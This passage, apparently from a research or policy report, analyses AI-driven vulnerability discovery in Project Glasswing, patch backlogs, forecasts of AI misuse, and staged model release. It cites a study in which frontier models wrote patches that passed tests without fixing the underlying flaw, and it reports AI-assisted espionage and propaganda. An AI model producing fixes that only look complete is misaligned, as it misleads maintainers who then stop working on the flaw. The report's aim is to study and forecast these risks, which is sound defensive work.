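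After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with the companies' own AI. If so, giving some firms early access also increased scrutiny of other firms' software.

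The move was smaller than the percentages suggest, because most researchers report flaws only occasionally. Among the 981 who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' code, the drop was about one flaw per person every two years. Part of it may also have begun earlier, since their reports on that code had been declining during 2025. The researchers were selected for having found flaws in 2024, and people chosen after a productive year tend to be less productive later.

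The Glasswing firms didn't run short of outside help either. Outside reports on their products roughly tripled after the launch, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have been using public AI models.

The timing allows another explanation for the move. It sped up after June, when more software companies got Mythos Preview and the public got Fable 5. Researchers with better tools of their own might have started searching unfamiliar code even without new competition.

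### A smaller share, but no fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws didn't measurably change, so the lower share doesn't mean that attacks fell by two-thirds.

Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The next year, the firms search harder and disclose 2,000, and attackers again exploit 14. The share halves to 0.7%, although the number of exploited flaws hasn't changed.

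This effect could explain the whole result. If the number of exploited flaws stays the same, the exploited share falls by 55% when disclosures grow by 120%, and by 67% when they triple. The actual group had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. Mosk accepts that the lower share reflects this dilution.

The change in the number of attacks is also uncertain because exploitation is rare. A 95% confidence interval calculated from Mosk's estimate runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40% in the number of flaws exploited within three months. Attacks that began after disclosure matter most to the worry that publishing so many flaws helps attackers, and for these the interval runs from a fall of almost 80% to nearly three times as many. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period were first exploited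 after disclosure and within 90 days, so the study can't settle the question.

The Chinese firms are a weak comparison group. Many of their exploited flaws are in routers and cameras, where observers tend to notice attacks late. The first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after publication for flaws in Chinese products, but on the day of publication for flaws in Glasswing firms' products. In the main study period, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products.

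Against the other comparison group, which doesn't have this problem, the three-month fall is statistically significant but the one-month fall isn't. The programme also has so few firms that the usual calculations may overstate how precise these results are, and Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

The extra flaws could still have been worth finding. A widely used score that predicts exploitation rated them about as dangerous at disclosure as earlier ones, but it relies heavily on a flaw's general features and may not reflect what attackers want. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly matching the rise in disclosures. Attackers had more flaws and exploit code available but did not visibly use more of them.

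If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen by the end of the study. Most of the exploits attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch. The Glasswing firms also normally have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

### 217 fixes and 4,866 open reports

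While partners searched their own products, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of the results. By 2 November Anthropic had 37,966 findings, 7,349 of them in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger findings.

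| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher patch rate for the same day, about 12% of reported flaws compared with about 4% in the ledger. Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, of which 629 were patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every finding with a released fix, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only findings with the status "fixed".

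Reports are arriving much faster than patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of those reports will never need a patch because they don't describe a security flaw. Anthropic has people check many findings before it reports them, but some maintainers ask to receive all findings unchecked. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program used on very many devices, assessed 25 of the 34 reports published from a later batch. He rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity.

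Curl's results are far worse than Anthropic's stated accuracy of 94.2%. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. Cornelißen notes that it also counts as valid any duplicates and any problems that maintainers decline to fix. Curl is only one project, and many people had already searched its code for flaws, so its rejection rate may be unusually high. The true number of dangerous flaws in the backlog is probably well below 4,458, but nobody knows by how much.

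VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws matter to attackers. It counted 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. But the low exploitation rate could mean either that attackers didn't want these flaws or that defenders repaired them before attackers could use them. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the view that finding more flaws isn't enough.

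The ledger also contains little information about Glasswing's large corporate partners, because it leaves out flaws that companies like Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck's 217 fixes mostly show how open-source maintainers have coped, while Mosk's study is mainly about companies with large security teams.

### Quick repairs and a growing queue

Mosk found no sign that vendors fixed flaws more slowly after the launch. The evidence comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which tells vendors about flaws that outsiders find and records the date of each report. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of Linux software, who had no access to the model, still released fixes for Glasswing flaws a median of one day after publication.

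Fixes may be no slower than before the launch and still be slow. Before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a vulnerability reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and they fixed only 28% within 90 days. The post-launch data are too imprecise to show whether that share changed.

A large backlog can build up without changing these times. Suppose a company's engineers can repair 100 flaws a month. Its own searches find 60 and outsiders report 40, so every flaw gets attention right away. Then AI raises the company's own discoveries to 400 a month. If the engineers still start with the 40 outside reports, those take no longer than before. But the engineers then have time for only 60 of the company's own discoveries, so 340 join a private queue each month. After six months, 2,040 flaws are waiting, and the public record shows only the quick repairs. Even if the company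 doubled its repairs to 200 a month, the queue would grow by 240 a month.

Companies have good reason to work in that order. An outside researcher usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the details become public, whereas flaws found by the company's own staff have no such deadline.

The open-source figures from May show the same thing. According to Anthropic's update, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers only finished patches. Some of the open reports had only just arrived, and Anthropic may have missed patches released without an announcement. But it also acknowledged that it was adding to the load on maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

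The companies' private queues could be large too. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them undisclosed. Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms amounts to about 470 extra disclosures a month. The difference doesn't directly measure the queue, because the figures cover different groups and companies like Cloudflare can repair flaws without disclosing them. Still, several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before, while disclosures rose two- to threefold.

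None of these figures covers the last step, when users install the fix. Mosk could observe when a vendor released a patch but not how many computers received it.

### What limits repair

To show which step holds up repairs, Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of an accepted fix into finding possible flaws, checking them, preparing a repair and getting it through the maintainers' review.

An invented example shows that making discovery cheaper may save little, and much less than making it more accurate. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws for $20,000. Checking them costs $200 each, or $200,000 in total, and half turn out to be real. For each of those 500 flaws, preparing a repair costs $400 and the maintainers' review costs $300. The total is $570,000, or $1,140 per fix. If the model were free, a fix would still cost $1,100. If only a quarter of the reports were real,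 a fix would cost $1,580, because people would check more false alarms for each real flaw.

Anthropic has run into this limit itself. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but people had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. To reduce its own load, curl has since late October accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too.

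AI could also help defenders repair more flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, businesses that used Claude Opus 4.7 to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though that count doesn't measure the quality of the patches. These businesses could change their code without waiting for a volunteer to review it.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested patch quality by asking ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, varying the instructions and the help each model got. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program worked. Often they blocked one route and left others open, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't address the cause. Six difficult flaws can't represent everyday repairs, and newer models may do better.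 But an incomplete patch that looks complete could be worse than an open report, since maintainers would stop working on the flaw.

Maintainers also have less time now to fix flaws. On 16 November, Anthropic cut the time it waits before publishing a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Secrecy protects users less if other people are finding the same flaws. The ledger suggests this is happening, as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 two months later. VulnCheck attributes them to others finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, though some could be repeated findings by Anthropic's own models.

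A shorter deadline may persuade maintainers to fix these flaws first, but it doesn't give them more people. If a serious flaw takes 60 days to repair, the old deadline left users 30 days to install the patch before the details came out. Under the new one, attackers get the details 30 days before a patch exists, unless Anthropic grants an extension.

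## Building the lags into misuse forecasts

Researchers and governments have published forecasts of AI misuse since at least 2018, and several are now old enough to check. These were more accurate about what AI could do for attackers than about when attackers would use it on a large scale.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, which puts the deadline for its predictions at February 2023, although a co-author quoted by the University of Cambridge put the horizon at five to ten years. Its main prediction was that AI would make labour-intensive attacks cheaper, so that more people would carry them out against more targets. One example was spear phishing, in which the attacker researches each victim and writes a personal message.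 Spear phishing works better than mass phishing but takes much more labour, and Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off.

They were right about the capability but expected it somewhat too early. Fully automated personal emails matched those of human experts in Heiding's trial, which took place after the five-year deadline but well within ten years. However, criminals first adopted language models for bulk spam. In April 2025, models wrote about half of the spam Barracuda caught, but only 14% of business email compromise messages.

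Brundage and colleagues also wrote short scenarios, which they said were not definitive forecasts. In one, large companies use AI to find flaws in their own software, and "after a year or two" criminal gangs use the same methods to spread ransomware. Fully patched systems mostly resist it, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices. As with Conficker and Mirai, many devices remain unprotected long after others are secured. But only in May 2026, more than eight years after the scenarios were published, did Google report that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw and planned to use it widely.

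In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. All four later happened, but the warning included no estimate of when they would. DC Weekly began publishing machine-written articles 55 months after the warning, and the share of spam written by language models reached half after 74 months.

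Those later attackers had much better models than GPT-2. GPT-2 users needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. A spammer would have had to read every sample before sending it. Six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI still planned to release the full model unless it learned of misuse or a partner's findings changed its mind, and it released it that November.

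Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the next model, GPT-3, on six propaganda tasks in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme and did reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a slant. In one survey, the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans. CSET concluded that foreign governments could build and use such systems, but that it was "hard to know whether they will choose to do so".

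That forecast about capability held up well. Twenty-eight months later, DC Weekly was using a model to rewrite slanted news articles. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the study also found that no existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. In October 2026, the most successful Russian campaign OpenAI had reported still relied on local employees for much of its writing. CSET also warned that governments could flood the internet with messages, and it was right about the volume. One Chinese unit counted more than 50,000 posts, but hardly anyone responded to them.

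The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave clearer dates for its predictions. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the two years from January 2024, predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It got the order right, as spammers adopted language models quickly, while the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic said an AI agent mostly carried out came in September 2025.

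The predicted rise in attacks is harder to check. The NCSC later reported handling 430 incidents in a year, up 16% from 371, but that total doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The same announcement repeated an NCSC view that AI would help cyber defence more than it helps attackers, but it didn't state a period, so nobody can judge whether that prediction was right.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" between then and 2027. About 18 months later, Google's analysts described an attack on French websites with no human involvement at any stage. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35% on the British government's probability scale, so one such event doesn't prove the judgement was poor. It's also unclear whether the attack was "advanced", since the attackers left plenty of traces and the NCSC hadn't defined the term.

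In the same assessment, the NCSC expected AI to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. VulnCheck's count of flaws that attackers used within 31 days barely changed between 2024 and early 2026, although Google's narrower count rose. The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. It therefore assumed that defenders would lag, but did not estimate by how long.

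### Errors about capability and errors about speed

A forecast of widespread misuse can be wrong because the tool arrived earlier or later than expected, or because attackers adopted it at a different speed. Suppose someone predicted in 2019 that cheap, fluent models would be available in January 2020 and would write half of all spam three years after that. ChatGPT actually came out at the end of November 2022, and models were writing half of all spam 29 months later. That was a little over two years later than forecast, because the tool arrived almost three years late but adoption took seven months less than predicted.

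A forecaster who recorded only the final miss might wrongly conclude from this case that criminals are slower than people think, which would make the next forecast worse.

Forecasts of capability have also erred in both directions. The 2018 ransomware scenario allowed too little time for AI to become good at finding and exploiting flaws. The NCSC's 2025 judgement probably allowed too much time for agents to become able to run whole attacks. These are a few well-known forecasts by people who worried about misuse, so they can't show how often forecasts in general are too early or too late.

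### Intervals to start from

The recorded intervals give a forecaster somewhere to start, provided that the new case resembles the old one.

| Interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's announcement to public release of a similar model | 2 months | Access, with safeguards still in place |
| Face generator's release to a suspected spy's profile | 4 months | First known use |
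| Claude Code's release to a state-backed attack | At most 7 months | First known use of an agent for espionage |
| ChatGPT's release to DC Weekly's switch | 10 months | Adoption by one propaganda site |
| ChatGPT's release to half of spam | 29 months | Use at scale by bulk senders |
| ChatGPT's release to 14% of business email compromise | 29 months | Partial adoption in targeted fraud |
| Face generator's release to most influence networks Meta removed | Up to 4 years | Use at scale among networks that Meta caught |
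| Public report on default passwords to Mirai | 41 months | Known method to a far more successful tool |
| Mirai's code becoming public to new operators overtaking the original | 2 weeks | Spread of a free, working tool |
| One mass-market exploit to its replacement, 2009–12 | About 2 years | How long attackers kept an old tool |
| McColo's shutdown to full recovery of spam | About 4 months | Rebuilding after a setback |
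| Flaw's disclosure to evidence of attack, early 2026 | Median 80 days | Newly exploited flaws of all ages |
| Research on statistical spam filters to a product with one | More than 4 years | A defence's invention to its availability |
| Outside report to a fix at Glasswing firms | About 110 days | Repair by the vendor, before installation |
| Serious web flaw to its repair by an organisation | 48–76 days | Repair of flaws that attackers mostly ignore |
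| Mirai's code becoming public to laws on shared passwords | 39 and 91 months | Protection for new devices in California and Britain |

The first known uses came four to ten months after a tool's release, while use at scale took about two and a half to four years. These are famous cases and don't include tools that criminals tried and dropped, so the true range for a new tool extends further at the slow end.

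Each of the intervals for defence covers only part of the defender lag, so a forecaster has to add the missing stages. A vendor's 110 days leave out installation, and the password laws leave out devices that people already owned.

The starting date can affect the measured lag as much as the choice of case does. Language models took 74 months to generate half of spam counting from GPT-2's announcement, but 29 months counting from ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's release is the better starting point for spam because GPT-2 was too unreliable to write unsupervised. The count should start when someone shows that a tool can do the attacker's job reliably enough to be useful.

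### A forecast for one kind of attack

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates an agent that can break into small companies' networks on its own. A forecast of when criminals will use it should consider different types of criminals separately, because their needs differ. The NCSC did this well in 2024 by rating three groups of attackers on five tasks. It expected AI to help organised crime groups much more with phishing than with writing malware and exploits.

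A narrower question is when ransomware gangs will use such agents against small companies. The forecaster could define scale as agents taking part in a quarter of these attacks, and coverage as 80% of small companies having a defence that stops them. Other thresholds would also work, as long as someone can measure them later.

The access lag depends mainly on how soon another developer publishes an equivalent model or criminals defeat the safeguards on the original. The forecaster might treat lags of three months and nine months as equally likely.

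The adoption lag depends on whether gangs can buy a working tool. If someone sells one, three months seems reasonable, since Mirai's new operators needed only weeks. If each gang has to build its own, 24 months may be closer. The forecaster puts the chance that someone sells a working tool at 40%.

To estimate the defender lag, Brundage and colleagues suggest asking how broadly the defence applies and who can install it. A defence that must be tailored to each kind of attack takes longer and costs more. Governments and large companies usually get new defences first, while small companies and individuals depend on cheap ones or on protection already built into common products. The lag might be 18 months if a large software provider can switch the defence on for its customers, or 30 months if small companies must buy it themselves. The forecaster thinks the two cases are equally likely.

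These numbers are invented, and real forecasts would use a continuous range instead of two values. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to get such ranges from experts. Each expert gives a best estimate and an interval, the group discusses its disagreements, and everyone estimates again. Murray and colleagues use the method for probabilities and losses, but it would work for dates too. Asking about each lag separately would show whether experts disagree about the technology, the criminals or the defenders.

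### Why a single best guess misleads

Using one best guess for each lag can hide most of the expected harm. Suppose the defender lag is 9 months and the attacker lag is equally likely to be 1 month or 17. There is a 50% chance that attackers get an 8-month head start, but a forecast that uses only the average attacker lag, which is also 9 months, would show no gap.

If defenders take nine months to adapt and attackers take one, the exposure gap lasts eight months and causes 800 units of harm at 100 units a month. If attackers take 17 months, defences arrive eight months early and there is no harm. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected harm is 400 units, because early defences in the slow case don't repair any of the damage in the fast case.

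Relying on the best guess also hides the benefit of faster defences. If defenders could finish in month 5 instead of month 9, the expected loss would halve to 200 units, but a forecaster who looked only at the averages would see no gap in either case.

The ransomware forecast has the same problem. If the lags are independent, it gives these results:

| Access lag | Adoption lag | Chance | Attacker lag | Gap if defenders take 18 months | Gap if defenders take 30 months |
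|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 20% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 20% | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 30% | 27 months | 0 | 3 months |
| 9 months | 24 months | 30% | 33 months | 0 | 0 |

The expected gap between attackers and defenders is about six and a half months. Subtracting the average attacker lag of 21.6 months from the average defender lag of 24 months gives only 2.4 months. Nearly all of the expected gap comes from cases where someone sells a working tool.

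It is risky to assume that attackers' and defenders' lags are independent, because some defenders act only after attacks become common, as Murphy and Stone observed of many smaller firms. If defenders in the simpler example need eight months from the day attackers reach scale, the gap lasts eight months whether attackers take 1 month or 17 to get there, and the expected loss doubles from 400 units to 800.

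### Updating on named signs

The forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the estimates. For the ransomware case, the most important would be a packaged tool with repeat customers and believable results. Suppose such a tool would appear early in 90% of cases where packaged tools spread quickly, and in 15% of the others. Its appearance raises the chance of fast adoption from 40% to 80%:

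(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.8

The expected gap then almost doubles, to about 12 months.

An advertisement alone is much weaker evidence, because sellers of criminal chatbots have often advertised products that didn't work or did little that ChatGPT couldn't. If an advertisement would also appear in 60% of the cases where adoption is slow, it raises the chance of fast adoption to only 50% and the expected gap to about eight months.

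Claims by security researchers and companies need the same scrutiny. Dupont and colleagues point to a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management, which claimed that 80% of ransomware used AI. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the figure. A forecaster who had accepted it would have concluded that adoption was already complete.

Falling prices may mean that a tool has become easier to make, but a lack of buyers would also push prices down. Another sign is that old methods are failing, since a gang that earns less from ordinary phishing has more reason to try an agent. An equivalent open-weight model would end the access lag immediately, but the adoption lag would remain uncertain.

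The absence of these signs is also evidence. If agents still take part in hardly any ransomware attacks at month 13, the two short attacker lags in the table are no longer possible. That leaves lags of 27 and 33 months, and the expected gap drops to less than one month. This inference holds only if investigators could have detected the agents' involvement, which they often can't.

### Forecasts that prompt defences

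A good forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Brundage and colleagues expected developers and regulators to limit access to powerful AI, and hoped reports like theirs would encourage this. Lohn values predictions about AI and cyber conflict partly because they give society time to prepare.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,000 units of harm from automated phishing, and email providers then introduce a filter that prevents 700, so the observed harm is 300. Critics may call the forecast alarmist, while supporters may credit it with the whole reduction, even if the providers had already planned the filter. We can't tell from the observed harm alone whether either side is right.

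Publishing two forecasts would help, one that assumes defences stay as they are and one that includes the response the forecaster expects. Recording when and why defenders decided to act would make both easier to judge. For example, a filter that was already in development before the forecast appeared belongs in both versions.

CSET's 2021 study shows how difficult this can be. CSET advised defenders to target fake accounts and other infrastructure that spreads propaganda, because machine-written text would be hard to recognise. Social media companies have removed many such accounts, and the influence campaigns that OpenAI later reported mostly reached few people. But Meta was already removing networks of fake accounts before the study, so we can't attribute the campaigns' small audiences to CSET's advice.

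Attackers may also respond to defenders' plans, as Conficker's creators did when a coalition worked to stop their worm. A forecast may therefore underestimate later harm if it assumes that a new defence will stay as effective as it was at first.

### Will attackers adopt faster?

Past lags were partly due to a shortage of skilled people, which agents could remove. If an agent can turn a description of an attack into working software, a wait like the 41 months before Mirai could almost disappear. The work-averse attacker model supports this prediction, because in that model long waits result from the effort of developing exploits.

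Model updates could shorten the lag further. A gang that already uses a commercial agent gets the next model's abilities through the same account. It doesn't have to find a new supplier or learn a new program, so it may start using a new capability within days if the safeguards allow it.

There is still little evidence of a general speed-up, because the known cases involving AI agents are isolated and catalogues of exploited flaws show no clear jump in early attacks. Many criminals also have problems that better software doesn't solve, such as finding an audience or collecting money without being arrested. Gangs may distrust a new tool or see no need for one.

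Forecasters should expect lags to change most in tasks where skill was the main obstacle, such as developing exploits, and less in tasks that depend on reaching people or moving money. For exploit development, they should start from the range of lags in the older cases and give more weight to lags of a few months, while keeping some chance that the lag will be several years.

Agents may also shorten the defender lag, but people still have to review and install patches. Attackers could therefore speed up more than defenders, even if both use the same agent.

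How capable AI will become is also uncertain. Lohn distinguishes five levels of AI improvement: today's systems, reliable and independent systems, expert-level systems, systems that reach what now seem to be hard limits, and systems that break those limits. A forecaster could estimate the lags separately for each level and give each level a probability. This would have suited the NCSC's 2024 assessment, which assumed no major breakthrough and warned that one could change its conclusions about malware and zero-days.

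### Models that combine benchmarks with expert estimates

The most detailed published models of AI misuse estimate how much harm a given capability could cause, but mostly leave out when. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Murray works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. For each kind of attack, the basic calculation is:

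expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as gaining access and moving through the network. The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total loss. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had developed the link between benchmark scores and risk.

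In a hypothetical case, 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $10 million. If AI raises each of the first three figures by a fifth, to 120 gangs, 12 attempts per gang and a 6% success rate, the yearly loss rises by 73%, to about $17.3 million.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. Where the team could compare them, the models' estimates of added risk were lower and less uncertain than the humans'. The two apparent decreases in risk, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, may partly reflect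 the models' tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The calculation also assumes that all attackers have full access to the AI system and use it. The team left out new defences because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders, though it says that others could add them. These choices in effect set the access and adoption lags to zero and make the defender lag permanent. Faster adoption by attackers would justify leaving out defenders' response at first, but not indefinitely.

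Adding the lags could greatly change the result. In the invented case, AI adds about $7.3 million of harm a year once every gang uses it. Suppose 25% of gangs use it in the first year, 75% in the second and all of them in the third. Suppose also that defences stop 80% of the added harm to the targets they cover, and that they cover no targets in the first year, half in the second and 90% in the third. If the added harm is proportional to the share of gangs using AI, it totals about $7.1 million over three years, compared with $21.8 million without the lags and defences.

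Dates would also make such models easier to test. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the modelers can review it. But no change in the first year might mean only that attackers hadn't adopted the tool yet. Reviewers could check a model much sooner if it predicted, say, 25% adoption in the first year.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models some differences in access, with adjustments for how a developer releases an AI model, but it sets the benefit of AI for defenders to zero. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is not neutral. It offers as a judgement, not a measurement, that AI defences are most mature against common, mass-market attacks, so its estimates probably overstate net harm most for those attacks. It also warns that attack volume may grow faster than its model allows if agents can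 launch attacks without people.

Models from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, include defenders' response over time. In these models, flaws arrive, wait for a patch and leave when they get one. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that even if AI speeds up attack and defence equally, successful exploits can become more frequent. For example, when there is a large backlog of flaws, doubling both speeds doubles how many flaws defenders patch each month, but also how many attackers exploit. Real patching data in the same paper have a long tail of very slow repairs, so using an average repair time would miss much of the risk.

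*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers who gather around a flaw for as long as it stays open. The expected number of exploits remains finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the effective rate of patching. A simplified version shows why the patching rate matters so much. Suppose one attacker makes one attempt a day at first, and the number of attackers then grows at a constant rate. Defenders patch the flaw at another constant rate:

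expected attempts before the patch = 1 / (patching rate − attackers' growth rate)

With a patching rate of 8% a day and growth of 5%, the formula gives about 33 attempts. If growth rises to 7%, it gives 100. At 8% or more it has no finite answer, although in practice attackers and targets would run out. When the two rates are close, a small error in either can change the forecast greatly.

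## Staged-release decisions when defenders need time

Forecasts of how quickly attackers and defenders adapt matter most to a developer deciding when, and to whom, to release a new model. Staging the release delays access for both attackers and people who would use the model well, so the developer needs to know what the extra time will achieve. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 and the deadlines that security researchers set for fixing software flaws are useful precedents.

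### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the time between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

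During the wait, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But comparing each version only with the one before it is risky, because a developer could take ten small steps that each looked harmless and end up with a model it would never have released in one go.

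Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though some people had discussed using the model for spam and phishing.

The wait didn't produce a working defence. In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector of machine-written text would probably have to be 99.9–99.99% accurate to be useful. By November, its detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly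 to help others study detection.

The delay also depended on other groups, any one of which could have ended it by publishing its own model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some groups had adopted staged release themselves. But according to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and intended to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI.

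Holding back GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, because spammers were slow to adopt language models even after much better ones became public. It was more useful as practice for later releases, and OpenAI kept to its schedule after larger models had appeared to give other developers a complete test case.

### The 90-day deadline

A researcher who finds a software flaw also has to decide how long to keep dangerous information from the public. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details. According to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

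Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, call the time before a flaw is made public the "protected period" and study how it affects the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. An invented example shows why a vendor may hurry only when it faces a deadline. Suppose a vendor can patch a flaw in 120 days at no extra cost, or in 60 days by spending $200,000 on more engineers. A few attackers already know about the flaw, and customers lose $5,000 a day until it is patched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses through refunds and lost sales. The extra 60 days would cost customers $300,000 but the vendor only $30,000, which is less than the $200,000 for more engineers, so the vendor takes 120 days.

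Now suppose the researcher will publish on day 90, after which customers would lose $100,000 a day until the patch was released. The slower patch would leave the flaw public and unpatched for 30 days and cost the vendor about $315,000, so hiring the engineers would now be cheaper.

The deadline works in this example because the vendor can finish the patch sooner by spending more money. If the vendor were two volunteers who needed 120 days regardless, publication on day 90 would cost their users an extra $2.85 million without speeding up the patch. Many of the open-source maintainers who received reports during Project Glasswing are in a similar position.

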